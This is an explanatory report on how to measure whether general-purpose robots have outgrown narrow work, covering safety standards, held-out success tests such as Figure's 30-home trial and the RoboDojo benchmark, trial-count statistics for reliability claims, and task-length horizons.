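# Measures that would show general-purpose robots are no longer confined to narrow work

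## What effective narrowness is and what would count as its end

A generalist robot runs on a single model and is meant to do many different tasks on instruction. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a machine that takes in a task instruction, for example in ordinary language, along with readings from cameras and other sensors, and acts on the world in response. Most working robots are not generalists. The International Federation of Robotics counted five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, according to Market Business News, and the large majority of such machines follow a script or a human operator. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times.

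Companies such as Figure, Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind now build robots on general models, but in paid work these robots mostly repeat a few jobs in places prepared for them. This combination of a general model and narrow use is called effective narrowness.

### How a general model ends up doing narrow work

A robot's policy is the model that turns camera images, sensor readings and an instruction into movements. Engineers used to train a policy from scratch for each task. To build a vision-language-action model, they instead start with a model trained on images and text, which already links the word "mug" to pictures of mugs, and then train it to output robot movements.

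The movement data come largely from teleoperation, in which a person directly controls the robot remotely. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a well-known set of test tasks for humanoids said that someone usually teleoperates the robot through the task hundreds of times, and engineers train a model on the resulting data. Fine-tuning is further training of a general model on examples of one task or one site.

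Much of the narrowness comes from fine-tuning. A fine-tuned robot still accepts any sentence as an instruction, but it works well only on tasks for which somebody has collected examples. Rivière and Denain found that harder manipulation tasks still need fine-tuning for the best results, and that it can be expensive. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot an easy version of shoelacing, and the robot succeeded 70% of the time. A messier version took 3,000 demonstrations, and the robot succeeded 40% of the time. A factory that needs 99% success has a strong reason to concentrate its effort on one job.

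A general model can also be the best way to build a robot that does only one job. The Toyota Research Institute compared a fine-tuned general model with single-task models over 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts, and the general model matched or beat them on nearly all tasks. A company may therefore adopt a general model even if it wants only one job done, so a robot's use of one is weak evidence about the range of its work.

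### One robot, one job: Figure 02 at BMW

In 2025 BMW tested Figure 02, a humanoid from the California company Figure AI, at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. According to BMW Group's *Leipzig debut* (2026), the robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 operating hours over ten months and helped build more than 30,000 X3 cars. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reports that BMW used two robots.

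The robot always did the same job, taking parts from racks or bins and setting them on a fixture for conventional industrial robots to weld. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* lists the requirements: three parts per load, each within 5 millimeters of its place, with 37 seconds for loading in an 84-second cycle. Figure also aimed for more than 99% of loads correct per shift, with nobody having to pause or reset the robot, but gives no achieved rate beside these goals. The published totals work out to about 72 parts an hour, or one load every two and a half minutes. That is well short of the required pace, although idle time on the line could account for some of the gap.

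BMW also chose and prepared the robot's workplace. It picked the body shop because automation there was already high and the staff had experience with new technology. Automated carts already brought most of the material to the line. The company revised its safety concept with "additional barriers and partitions" and improved the 5G coverage in the hall. BMW Group reports that the robot learned its motions in a laboratory before it started working shifts.

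Neither company's account identifies the model that controlled the robot. The case is therefore firm evidence of a general-purpose body doing narrow work, but weaker evidence about a general policy. For the successor, Figure 03, BMW chose another single job at Spartanburg. In *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, BMW's press officer Torka describes it as picking unsorted parts out of large containers and arranging them in a trolley. At Leipzig, BMW was more ambitious and planned to test a wheeled humanoid, AEON, in both battery assembly and component production, but it still picks the jobs and fits the robot to each in stages.

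### Narrow by design and narrow in effect

The barriers at Spartanburg and the robot's single job have different causes. A robot is narrow by design when something in the machine or its workplace stops it from doing other work, such as a fence, a cap on force or a program that contains no other movements. A better policy does not remove these limits. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, reserves its lightest class for robots that do not exceed 10 kilograms of moving mass, 50 newtons of force or 250 millimeters per second. A 50-newton cap enforced by hardware applies regardless of what the robot has learned.

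A robot is effectively narrow when no outside restriction, such as a fence, confines it to a few jobs, but it fails at other jobs, needs help with them, or costs too much to teach. A much better control policy could reduce this kind of narrowness, for example by enabling the robot to unload an unfamiliar dishwasher that had defeated it the day before, but it would not remove a fence.

This matters most to people who have to write a safety case, a documented argument that a machine is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. ISO 12100, the general standard on machine risk (reproduced in Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery*, 2012), requires the designer to first set the limits of the machine, including its intended use and any "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The designer then identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, and reduces them. ISO 10218 now adopts this entire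 procedure. Hartmann and colleagues found that the risk assessment chapter in its first part, which addresses robot makers, has shrunk to a single requirement to follow ISO 12100.

The second part addresses integrators, the firms that install robots at a site. According to ISO's *Robotics* (2025), it covers the significant hazards that arise "when used as intended" and under misuse that the integrator can reasonably foresee. The integrator assesses the whole application, which includes the workpieces and the task program as well as the robot. The 2025 edition drops the term "collaborative robot" because safe work beside people depends on the whole application, not just the robot.

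Under this scheme, a new job counts as a new application, and somebody has to assess it again. That suits a sheet-metal loader much better than a robot whose owner can ask for anything, and ISO 10218 in any case excludes household products, service robots and places open to the public. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) considers a kitchen robot and concludes that the applicable requirements depend on its intended use and the hazards that assessors identify, and that success at the task does not establish safety. Sinha and colleagues consider a complete list of hazards infeasible. Their examples include a home robot mixing bleach with ammonia, giving a baby whole blueberries or letting a blanket lie on top of a heater, none of which a cap on force would prevent.

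Problems are likely to start with the hazards an assessor leaves out. An assessor who omits cleaning chemicals because the robot cannot open a bottle is relying on an inability that a software update can remove without any change to the paperwork. Saying that the maker never intended such use is not much help either. ISO 12100 counts as foreseeable any misuse that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour", and it is easy to predict that people will ask a capable household robot to clean the bathroom.

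Robots have quickly overcome some of these inabilities. The designer of the humanoid test tasks told Scientific American that he had wildly underestimated what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers, without a sense of touch. But the robots were far from dependable. Rivière and Denain put Physical Intelligence's average reliability on those tasks at about 52%. The company had collected under nine hours of data for most of them.

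### Four sources of confinement and six measures

The most obvious reason for a generalist robot to stay at narrow work is limited ability. The robot fails with unfamiliar objects, in a new building, or halfway through a long job. Two measures of this ability are the robot's success rate on places, objects and tasks absent from its training, and the length of task it can finish alone.

The need for human help is easier to miss, because a robot can look capable while a person handles what it can't do. Loki Robotics ran cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, but by its own account many unusual cases required teleoperation. According to Market Business News, 1X offers its home robot NEO with what the company calls basic autonomy and lets owners schedule remote expert supervision for harder tasks. The need for help can be measured by the share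 of the work that people do for the robot or step in to rescue.

Cost can keep even a capable, independent robot in narrow work. Rivière and Denain put the price of Figure's humanoid at $130,000, and each new job may require hours or weeks of demonstrations. The relevant measure has to include both the price of the robot and the cost of teaching it new jobs.

The maker's control of the model is a different sort of limit because it comes from a decision rather than a shortcoming. Sinha and colleagues point out that many policies are too large to run fully on the robot and depend on remote computers. A maker that runs those computers can restrict what the robot will do and lift the restriction later. The test of this control is the quality of open-weight policies, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. If a downloadable policy is as good as the maker's, a restriction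 does little to stop a person who has compatible hardware.

The remaining measure, shipments, reflects all four sources together. Buyers weigh ability, supervision and price, and how they use their robots shows whether confinement has eased in practice. Sales probably lag behind the other measures, so they are more useful for confirming a change than for predicting it. Any one of the four sources can keep a robot at a few jobs, so a good result on one measure is only weak evidence that confinement has ended. For example, a robot that folds any garment in any home is still effectively narrow if a remote operator controls the folding.

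### The claim to be tested

Effective narrowness will have ended when the same robot does an open-ended range of jobs in ordinary places among people, without being trained for the site or driven by a human.

Under this wording, a fleet of specialists does not count as general, even if together they can do many jobs. A robot may have practiced the same chores elsewhere, but it does not count if engineers have fine-tuned it on the customer's own kitchen. "Open-ended" means that the user picks the jobs and the maker has not listed them in advance. "Among people" excludes machines such as Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that handles a wide variety of warehouse goods at close to human speed but works in a zone without humans.

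The claim does not specify how often the robot has to succeed. The required rate depends on the setting. Rivière and Denain use thresholds of 90% for the main household chores and 99% for warehouse picking.

### The picture in February 2026

Their review is a useful baseline. They chose 14 tasks in industry, the home and navigation, looked for the best robot of any shape for each task, and placed the task at one of five stages.

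| Stage | Meaning | Tasks at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects precisely; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the required skills with reasonable reliability in controlled settings | Sorting packages on a conveyor; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
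| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or scope | Transporting a person inside a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value | Picking and placing varied items; maneuvering underwater |

No household task had got beyond the laboratory stages. Rivière and Denain explain the pattern by how controlled the surroundings are or how much error they tolerate. A warehouse operator can design the building around the robot. A robot crossing a room can safely be 10 centimeters off course, but one reaching for a glass will fail if it is off by that much. Robots typically took three to ten times as long as people, but speed mattered less than one might expect because a machine that works 20 hours a day can make up much of the difference.

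They judged the main bottleneck to be transfer, the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without extensive retraining. Most demonstrations used a robot fine-tuned for one task in one setting, and they advised against assuming transfer that hasn't been shown. In the home, laundry and tidying were partial exceptions. One Physical Intelligence model could fold 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. Another, trained on data from about 104 homes, tidied bedrooms it had not seen before, though often not on the first try.

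The laundry evidence also shows that a robot can be highly reliable without handling much variety. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success and no human intervention, and the company's machines have since folded over 200,000 towels for commercial clients. Physical Intelligence used a more varied pile and reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. DYNA's figures are better, but they come from flat, uniform pieces of cloth.

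The review takes the best robot for each task, so it cannot test the claim directly. All 14 tasks could reach production with 14 different machines, each as narrow as the welding arm. Much of the evidence also came from the companies' own demonstrations. The finding about transfer is the most likely to be out of date, because Figure reported in September 2026 that its humanoids had completed 56% of household trials in 30 homes where they had received no training.

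## Success on places, objects and tasks absent from training

Rivière and Denain found in February that robots transfer poorly to new objects, places and tasks. Measuring held-out success is the most direct way to check whether that still holds. A tester keeps certain places, objects or tasks out of the training data, has the robot attempt them, and divides successes by attempts.

A factory robot can do useful work for years despite scoring poorly on this measure, because it never leaves the building. Impressive demonstrations can also be limited to familiar settings. When Physical Intelligence released its model π0.5 in April 2025, it noted that engineers often train demonstration robots on data from the test scene or a very similar one. A high success rate in such a demonstration is weak evidence that the robot would succeed in an unfamiliar room.

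### Five ways for a test to be new

A tester can exclude places, objects, instructions, tasks or robot bodies from the training data. A new place is a home or building where no training data were collected, and a new object is a towel or mug that the policy has never handled. A new instruction uses wording that is absent from the training data, such as "the thing I drink from" for a mug. A new task is a result that the robot has not been trained to produce. A new body is a different arm, hand or set of cameras.

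New places, objects and tasks pose partly independent problems. *RDT2*, a paper on a general-purpose robot model, lists new homes, objects, instructions and robot arms as separate reasons why adapting a robot is costly. The model was trained on over 10,000 hours of demonstrations that people recorded with a handheld device, so the data are less tied to any one arm.

The ★-Gen taxonomy, which Jensen Gao and colleagues proposed in 2025, classifies changes by their effect on the robot's policy. A visual change alters what the cameras see, a semantic change alters what the instruction means, and a behavioral change alters the movements the robot has to make. A different tablecloth is usually just a visual change. A higher bed looks different and also requires a different reach, so it is both visual and behavioral. A new home combines several changes, and two homes can differ a lot in how much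 new movement they require. An average over homes would therefore hide a specific weakness, such as that of a robot that copes with any wallpaper but fails at high beds.

The meaning of "zero-shot" depends on what the tester held out of training. Figure's February 2025 announcement, *Helix*, used the term for new objects. By September 2026 the company was using it for new homes and new objects together, but neither use covers new tasks.

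A single percentage can hide the difference between success on new objects and success on new tasks. Suppose a company runs 100 trials, 80 with new objects and 20 with new tasks. If the robot succeeds in 56 of the new-object trials and none of the new-task trials, the company can truthfully report 56% success on things absent from training. Figure's test had the same headline figure but included no new tasks.

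### Figure's test in 30 homes

Figure published the results for its Helix 2.5 model on September 17, 2026, in the post *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*. Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), wrote that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and was doing tasks there without new training. He also posted about four hours of video.

Figure first trained the model on Index, its dataset of human behavior, and then fine-tuned it on examples of three chores collected in places other than the test homes. According to Леви's column *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Figure collects videos for Index through a smartphone app and wearable cameras, has more than 86,000 active participants a week, and adds about 35 minutes of video every second. Figure had first tried to buy data, but vendors could not supply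 the volume, diversity or quality it needed, according to its *Introducing Index*.

Park (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, sets out the conditions for success. To tidy a living room, the robot had to put all 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket. For the towel task, it had to fold four towels and put them all in a basket. To make a bed, it had to bring two pillows and both upper corners of the comforter to the head of the bed and spread the comforter flat. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) adds time limits of one minute per toy, three minutes per towel, and one minute for each pillow and each side of the comforter. The corners of a folded towel had to lie within about an inch of one another.

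Figure gave no partial credit. A trial counted as a failure if the robot folded a towel but left it on the table, or if a person stepped in for safety. To make the starting positions untidy, staff scattered the toys over floors, sofas and tables, dropped the towels without controlling how they lay, and pulled the bedding apart.

Figure also took some care to keep the test separate from training. It set aside the test toys, towels and bedding before the experiments began, and had an AI model and then human reviewers check that none of them appeared in the chore data. The beds, sofas and folding surfaces were those already in each home. For each chore, Figure used one fixed version of the model in all 30 homes, and Park reports that the company did not use test results to choose that version.

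Figure ran the same trials with a second set of policies to measure how much the human videos contributed. These had the same architecture, chore data and training settings, but started from random values instead of the model trained on Index. Infobae reports that the evaluation was blind.

| Chore | With Index training | Without Index training |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
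| Tidying toys | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Making beds | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| All three | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure's text gives the lower overall success rate as 9%, although 35 of 420 is 8.3%. The discrepancy doesn't change the finding that broad training on human behavior raised success almost sevenfold. Nothing else differed between the two sets of policies.

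Figure had collected examples of every chore the robot was asked to do. It also ran a separate fine-tuned version of the model for each chore, so no single version had to do all three or identify the requested chore from a sentence. A customer who bought this system would have a robot that could do three chores in most homes, some of the time. Helix 2.5 is therefore good evidence about new places and new objects, but no evidence about new instructions or new tasks.

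Infobae also reports that no single test chore made up more than 1.90% of the Index data. Figure offers this as a sign that the result does not depend on heavy practice of those chores. But that share can still be a lot of practice, because Index grows by 35 minutes of video per second, or about 50,000 hours a day, and 1.90% of one day's intake would be almost 1,000 hours. The check for repeated objects covered only the chore data, so some of the same toys and towels might well appear in the videos.

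Competitors were unusually critical. *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet Geek Park (极客公园), collects two responses. Tony Zhao, who runs the home-robot company Sunday Robotics, wrote that useful work requires both generalization and reliability, and pointed to the near-even odds of failure. Nikolai Ensslen, who co-founded the motion-control company Synapticon and now develops humanoid systems, argued that the numbers are proof that imitation learning does not generalize. In his view, a system generalizes only if it works in a new place every time.

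Zhao's objection is the better one. Ensslen's definition combines two quantities, how often the robot succeeds and how much its success rate drops in unfamiliar places. A robot that succeeds 56% of the time both where it trained and elsewhere is unreliable, but its skills have transferred fully. Figure's results may be fairly close to that case. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, an article by Tencent's technology desk (腾讯科技), reports that Helix 2.5 succeeded about as often in the new homes as the older Helix 02 had on the same task in the place where Figure trained it, and that Helix 2.5 needed half as much chore data. The two models differ in other ways, so this is only a rough comparison. A better one would test Helix 2.5 both in homes where it had trained and in homes where it had not.

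The scoring unit also matters. Sunday reported that its ACT-2 model folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%, compared with Figure's 62% for towels. But 极客公园 points out that each of Sunday's trials involved one garment, while each of Figure's involved four towels and a basket. If the four towels were independent and equally hard, 62% for the set would correspond to about 89% per towel. The same calculation gives about 94% per toy, even though the robot cleared the whole living room only 40% of the time. Sunday still comes out ahead, since 99.1% per garment would mean about 96% for a set of four, but the gap per item is much smaller than the gap between 99.1% and 62%. The independence assumption is generous, because a robot that misjudges one towel will often misjudge the next.

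The success rate does not reflect speed. *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (智东西, 2026) describes a video in which folding four towels took more than five minutes, under a twelve-minute limit.

The homes were real, but they were rentals, and the writer at 极客公园 thought they looked like 30 well-lit show apartments. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* lists things a household product would have to handle, including children, pets, stairs, hot appliances and fragile items. Figure's headline count of 183 failures also combines every kind of failure, so a toy left under the sofa counts the same as a safety stop, although only the safety stop would matter in a safety case.

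Figure expects more data to help. It trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, the largest eight times the smallest, and the error in predicting the robot's next movement fell steadily with each doubling. Figure used the smaller runs to predict the error of the largest run in advance, and missed by only 0.54% of the total change. Forecasting this error does not directly forecast how many chores a robot will complete, because a policy can predict the average movement slightly better and still drop a towel. According to Market Business News, Figure cautions that it has not solved general humanoid robotics.

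### How new a new task is

Physical Intelligence's π0.7, from April 2026, comes closer to testing new tasks. The company trained it on data from many robots and from non-robot sources. Besides the task name, it labeled the data with detailed descriptions, generated pictures of intermediate goals and notes about each recording, so that the model could combine skills from different recordings. In kitchens absent from its training, π0.7 followed instructions for jobs with several stages, including some that involved kitchen appliances.

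It also folded shirts, a task it had learned from other robots, on an arm for which the company had no folding data, and succeeded about 80% of the time. This is difficult because arms differ in reach, speed and grip, so the robot cannot simply replay movements recorded on another machine. If skills transfer between robots, an assessor who wants to know what a certain arm can do has to consider the skills learned from every robot in the training data.

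Physical Intelligence tested whether a robot running its π0.7 model could use an air fryer. The model had not been trained on that task, though its training data included fragments of the job. The robot did better when a person talked it through the steps than when it had only the overall instruction.

Whether a task counts as new depends on how it relates to the fragments of it that appear in the training data. Suppose the data show a robot closing an air fryer and, in a different recording, a robot putting food into a pot. To load the fryer, the policy must combine two learned skills in an order that nobody demonstrated. This is easier than learning to use a type of latch absent from the data, but it is also most of what people mean by a new task. Someone using an air fryer for the first time has already used drawers, handles and timers, but nobody would say that this experience was training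 on air fryers.

Requiring that no part of a task appear in training is too strict a standard for judging whether robots have moved beyond narrow work. It would exclude nearly every household chore, because almost all of them involve opening, grasping and placing. But if rewording the instruction for an old chore makes it a new task, a company can produce as many new tasks as it likes. The most useful dividing line is whether the policy has to produce a sequence of movements, or a use for an object, that no single training example contains.

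That line is hard to check from outside. A search of the training data can find recordings labeled "air fryer", but it may miss an unlabeled air fryer in the background of a cooking video. Large sets of human video make this harder, since a chore can be absent from every robot recording and still appear in thousands of clips of people doing it. A stronger check is to remove the most similar examples, train again and measure how far success falls. Figure's comparison was similar, but it removed the human videos and kept the chore data. The reverse would have measured how well Helix 2.5 does a task it has seen only in videos of people.

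A person who stands beside the robot and tells it each step aloud is helping it, so a success coached this way should not count as work done alone. If the coach instead writes the steps down once and the robot follows them in every kitchen, the steps are an instruction that takes fairly little effort to provide. Because both cases can produce the same success rate, a report of a coached result should state whether the coach reacted to what the robot was doing or fixed the words beforehand.

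### RoboDojo and its very low scores

Results on academic tests are much worse. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones, with results for 30 policies in simulation and ten of them on real robots. As of July 3, 2026, the best policy in simulation, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, completed 8.80% of its trials on average, compared with 76.03% for human experts who controlled the same simulated robot through virtual-reality equipment. On real arms, the best policy was π0.5, at 12.8%, while human operators completed every task.

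The simulated tasks fall into five groups, and each policy's overall rate is the average of its five group rates.

| Group | Tasks | Best policy in the group | Human operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed scenes and objects | 12 | 9.33% | 87.83% |
| Precision | 8 | 12.00% | 64.00% |
| Long jobs | 8 | 14.92% | 74.25% |
| Memory | 6 | 12.11% | 74.33% |
| New task specifications | 8 | 1.67% | 79.75% |

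The last group, of eight tasks, is the most relevant to effective narrowness. Chen and colleagues provided no training examples for these tasks, but chose them so that the necessary skills appeared elsewhere in the training data. In one, the robot has to pick up an object named in the instruction. It grasped many things in training, but never with that goal. This is novelty by recombination, as in the air fryer test, and the best policy succeeded in fewer than one trial in 50.

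Average scores in the group for changed scenes combine two very different results, because half of the trials used the familiar scene and half had different backgrounds, lighting, clutter and target objects. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA scored 11.77 out of 100, on a scale that gives credit for partial progress. This is the average of 21.98 in familiar scenes and 1.57 in changed ones. Spatial Forcing, which adds training on three-dimensional layout, was the most robust of the leading policies, but its score still fell from 21.25 to 6.98. These policies lose most of their ability when the scene changes, so Ensslen's charge fits them far better than it fits Helix 2.5.

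Poor transfer cannot explain all of the low scores. The policies tested on real arms had trained on every task, with 100 demonstrations of each, yet the best one failed in 87% of trials. Even in familiar simulated scenes, the top score was about 22 points. These results also differ in several other ways from those that companies publish.

The choice of tasks is probably the largest reason for the gap. A company picks chores that it has reason to think its robot can do. Chen and colleagues picked tasks to expose weaknesses. These included plugging in a charger, sliding tubes into narrow holes, and remembering an object that has passed on a conveyor and picking its match from the ones that follow. The uneven results across the real tasks support this explanation. Of π0.5's 23 successes in 180 real trials, 11 came from two tasks, stacking bowls and standing bottles upright, both on the same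 model of arm. Its success rates on those tasks were 60% and 50%, close to Figure's average.

The amount of training data also differs. RoboDojo has roughly 35 minutes per simulated task and an hour per real one. Physical Intelligence had up to nine hours for most of the humanoid test tasks mentioned earlier, possibly several times as much. Figure fine-tuned a separate version of Helix 2.5 for each chore, whereas most of the policies tested in RoboDojo's simulation had to learn 34 tasks at once, which in this respect makes RoboDojo the fairer test of a generalist robot.

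The 30 models tested do not include Helix 2.5 or π0.7, and π0.5 was more than a year old by the time of the test. The low scores therefore show what a laboratory can do with the policies available to it and a modest amount of data. The best private systems may score higher.

Simulation itself adds some difficulty. The skilled human operators failed almost a quarter of the simulated trials and none of the real ones, although the two sets of tasks were different. The policies also ranked differently, with InternVLA-A1 placing 17th in simulation and second on real arms.

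Strict scoring explains little of the gap, because Figure also required the robot to finish the whole job. RoboDojo's partial-credit scores are only modestly higher than its success rates. On real arms, π0.5 scored 22.9 points for progress and had a 12.8% completion rate, so most trials went wrong early. Chen and colleagues found that many policies failed to line up a key with its lock and pushed it forward anyway. Figure reports that Helix 2.5, by contrast, stepped back, changed its stance or walked around the bed to correct a bad fold. If this difference holds up in other tests, it would explain a good part of the gap, because nearly every long chore includes a mistake.

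The real trials also showed failures that a success rate doesn't measure. Several policies made jittery or repeated motions, and one, DM0, moved so erratically that it needed close watching and sometimes a safety intervention. DM0 scored zero on every task, but a policy that never moved would have received the same score with much less risk to people nearby.

Together, these results suggest that the best private systems have made substantial progress on new places and objects, while evidence on new tasks is thin and mostly poor. To settle the matter, an outside group would have to run Helix 2.5 or π0.7 on tasks that the company had not chosen, and no such comparison exists yet.

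### How many trials a reliability claim needs

A success rate from a limited number of trials is an estimate. For a success rate p measured over n independent trials, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Figure's 237 successes in 420 trials give a rate of 56.4% with a margin of about 4.7 percentage points, which is consistent with a true rate from about 52% to 61%.

The margin for each chore is wider, at about 8 points, because each had only 140 trials. The robot was clearly worse at tidying toys (40%) than at making beds (67%), but the difference between beds and towels (62%) could easily be due to chance.

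These calculations treat every trial as independent, but Figure ran an average of 14 trials in each home, with the same floor, lighting and furniture. If results within a home have a correlation of just 0.1, the 420 trials provide about as much information as 183 independent ones, and the margin grows to about 7 points. In the extreme case, where the outcome depended entirely on the home, there would be only 30 independent results and a margin of about 18 points. The true margin is probably much nearer the lower end, since the robot succeeded at least once in every home.

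If the robot succeeded at least once in each of 30 homes, the share of similar homes where it would always fail is unlikely to exceed about 10%. More trials in the same 30 homes would not lower that limit, so Figure would need the same result in about 300 homes to bring it down to 1%.

Small tests are much less informative than they look. Chen and colleagues ran ten trials per real task for each policy. Five successes in ten trials have a margin of error of about 31 percentage points, so a score on any one task is weak evidence. The average over all 180 trials is steadier. When the researchers repeated the whole test three times for three of the policies, the overall success rates had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 points. A company video of ten clean runs in a row is also weak evidence, because the company chooses which runs to publish, and a robot that fails one time in four would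 still succeed ten times in a row in about one of every 18 sets of ten.

High reliability is particularly expensive to demonstrate. Suppose that a maker wants to show 99.9% success. A robot that succeeds with probability 0.999 completes n trials without a failure with probability 0.999ⁿ. To rule out any lower rate with 95% confidence, the maker needs enough clean trials that this probability falls to 5% or less:

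0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995.

If no trial fails, the number of trials needed is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate the maker wants to exclude. That is about 30 trials for 90% success, 300 for 99% and 3,000 for 99.9%. With one failure, the requirement for 99.9% rises to about 4,700 trials.

A robot also has to be considerably better than the target to have a fair chance of passing. With a true success rate of 99.9%, it would complete 3,000 trials without a failure only about 5% of the time. Even a robot that fails a tenth as often, with a success rate of 99.99%, would fail the test about one time in four.

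No published test in unfamiliar homes comes near these numbers. Among the results above, Sunday's 778 successes in 785 attempts come closest in number of trials. They put the true success rate between roughly 98.2% and 99.6%, which excludes 99.9% under the conditions Sunday tested. At five minutes a trial, 3,000 towel trials would take one robot 250 hours, not counting the time to mess up the room again. A company with a few dozen robots could finish in a day or two, but finding enough different homes would be harder.

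The success rate a robot needs depends on how often it works and what happens when it fails. A household robot that does 20 chores a day would fail at nearly nine of them each day with a 56% success rate, but at only one every 50 days with a 99.9% rate. A maker may be content to show 90% for picking up toys, where a failure leaves a toy on the floor, but need far more than 99.9% for never putting a blanket on a heater. For risks like the heater, the maker should count dangerous outcomes separately from failed chores.

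The trials also apply only to the version of the policy the maker tested. If an update changes the trained parameters, the old results become indirect evidence, and the maker has to argue that the new version is at least as good or start counting trials again. Figure went from Helix 02 to Helix 2.5 in 2026, and the newer model started from a different kind of base. A maker that replaces its policy every few months may never complete 3,000 trials on one version before customers are using the next.

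## How long a task a robot can finish alone

A robot that folds towels well may still be unable to do the laundry, which also requires gathering the clothes, loading the machine, moving the wet load to a dryer and putting everything away. An early mistake can spoil every later step. Success rates on short chores don't show how much of such a job a robot could do before it needed a person. For software tasks, researchers measure the equivalent ability with a time horizon, the task length at which an AI system succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%.

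### How METR defines the time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, developed the measure and explains it in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It has more than a hundred software tasks, and for most of them it pays skilled professionals to do the work and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's success against the logarithm of the human time:

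p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which p(t) is 0.8. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) reports an average β of about 0.6 on software tasks, so doubling the length of a task multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8.

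The time horizon measures how difficult a task is by how long it takes people, not how long a machine can keep running. Repeating a task does not make it longer by this measure. In METR's example, solving 1,000 separate one-hour math problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because a thousand people could each solve one at the same time. A task counts as long when its later steps depend on what happened in the earlier ones.

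Two machines with the same 50% success rate can also differ in how consistently they do each task. A household robot might always manage the same half of its chores and never the others, so its owner can learn which ones to give it. Another might fail half the time at every chore, in which case its owner can't leave it alone with any of them, even though it can do a wider range. The language model GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, showed some of both patterns. On tasks near that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

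### Two hundred hours of parcels and four minutes of dishes

In May 2026 Figure livestreamed its humanoids sorting parcels. It had planned to stop after eight hours but let the demonstration continue, and Noqta (2026) gives Figure's total as about 249,560 packages in 200 hours, or one every 2.9 seconds. For each package, the robot picked it up, turned it shipping label down, and set it on a conveyor. A person takes about as long per package, so the run was a three-second task repeated about 250,000 times.

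Robots took turns during the 200-hour run, and none worked for all of it. The Star's *Robotics CEO vows no intervention in humanoids' viral trial run* (2026) reports that the robots ran on four-hour battery cycles. When power ran low, a robot signaled for a replacement and walked off to charge. According to Fox News, a stuck robot could reset automatically or give way to another, and Figure said that nobody controlled the robots remotely. These features make sense for a fleet, but they mean that one robot's failure did not end the run.

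The failure count was also generous. Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* reports that Adcock claimed "zero failures" after the first 30,000 packages. It also quotes the roboticist Ayanna Howard, who noticed barcodes facing the wrong way and a package knocked off the belt. Adcock's claim makes sense only if a failure meant that the whole line stopped.

Adcock told The Star that Figure was still aiming for 90% success at flipping packages for barcode scanning. At about 1,250 packages an hour, a robot that met this goal could leave up to 125 an hour unreadable. Somebody in a real depot would have to deal with those packages, but the demonstration's conveyor looped back to the chute, so a badly placed parcel came around again, according to techAU's *Figure’s fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours*.

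The run is still good evidence of durability and speed. Rivière and Denain judged that Figure's robot handled parcels roughly four times slower than an average worker in an earlier one-hour demonstration.

DYNA documented its 24-hour napkin-folding run better because it scored each napkin. The robot folded about 850 napkins without human help and had a success rate of 99.4%, which means around five failures. If failures come at random, it has an even chance of folding 115 napkins in a row, which would take more than three hours. But the task is only one napkin long, because no napkin depends on the one before it, even though a company could easily advertise the result as a three-hour horizon.

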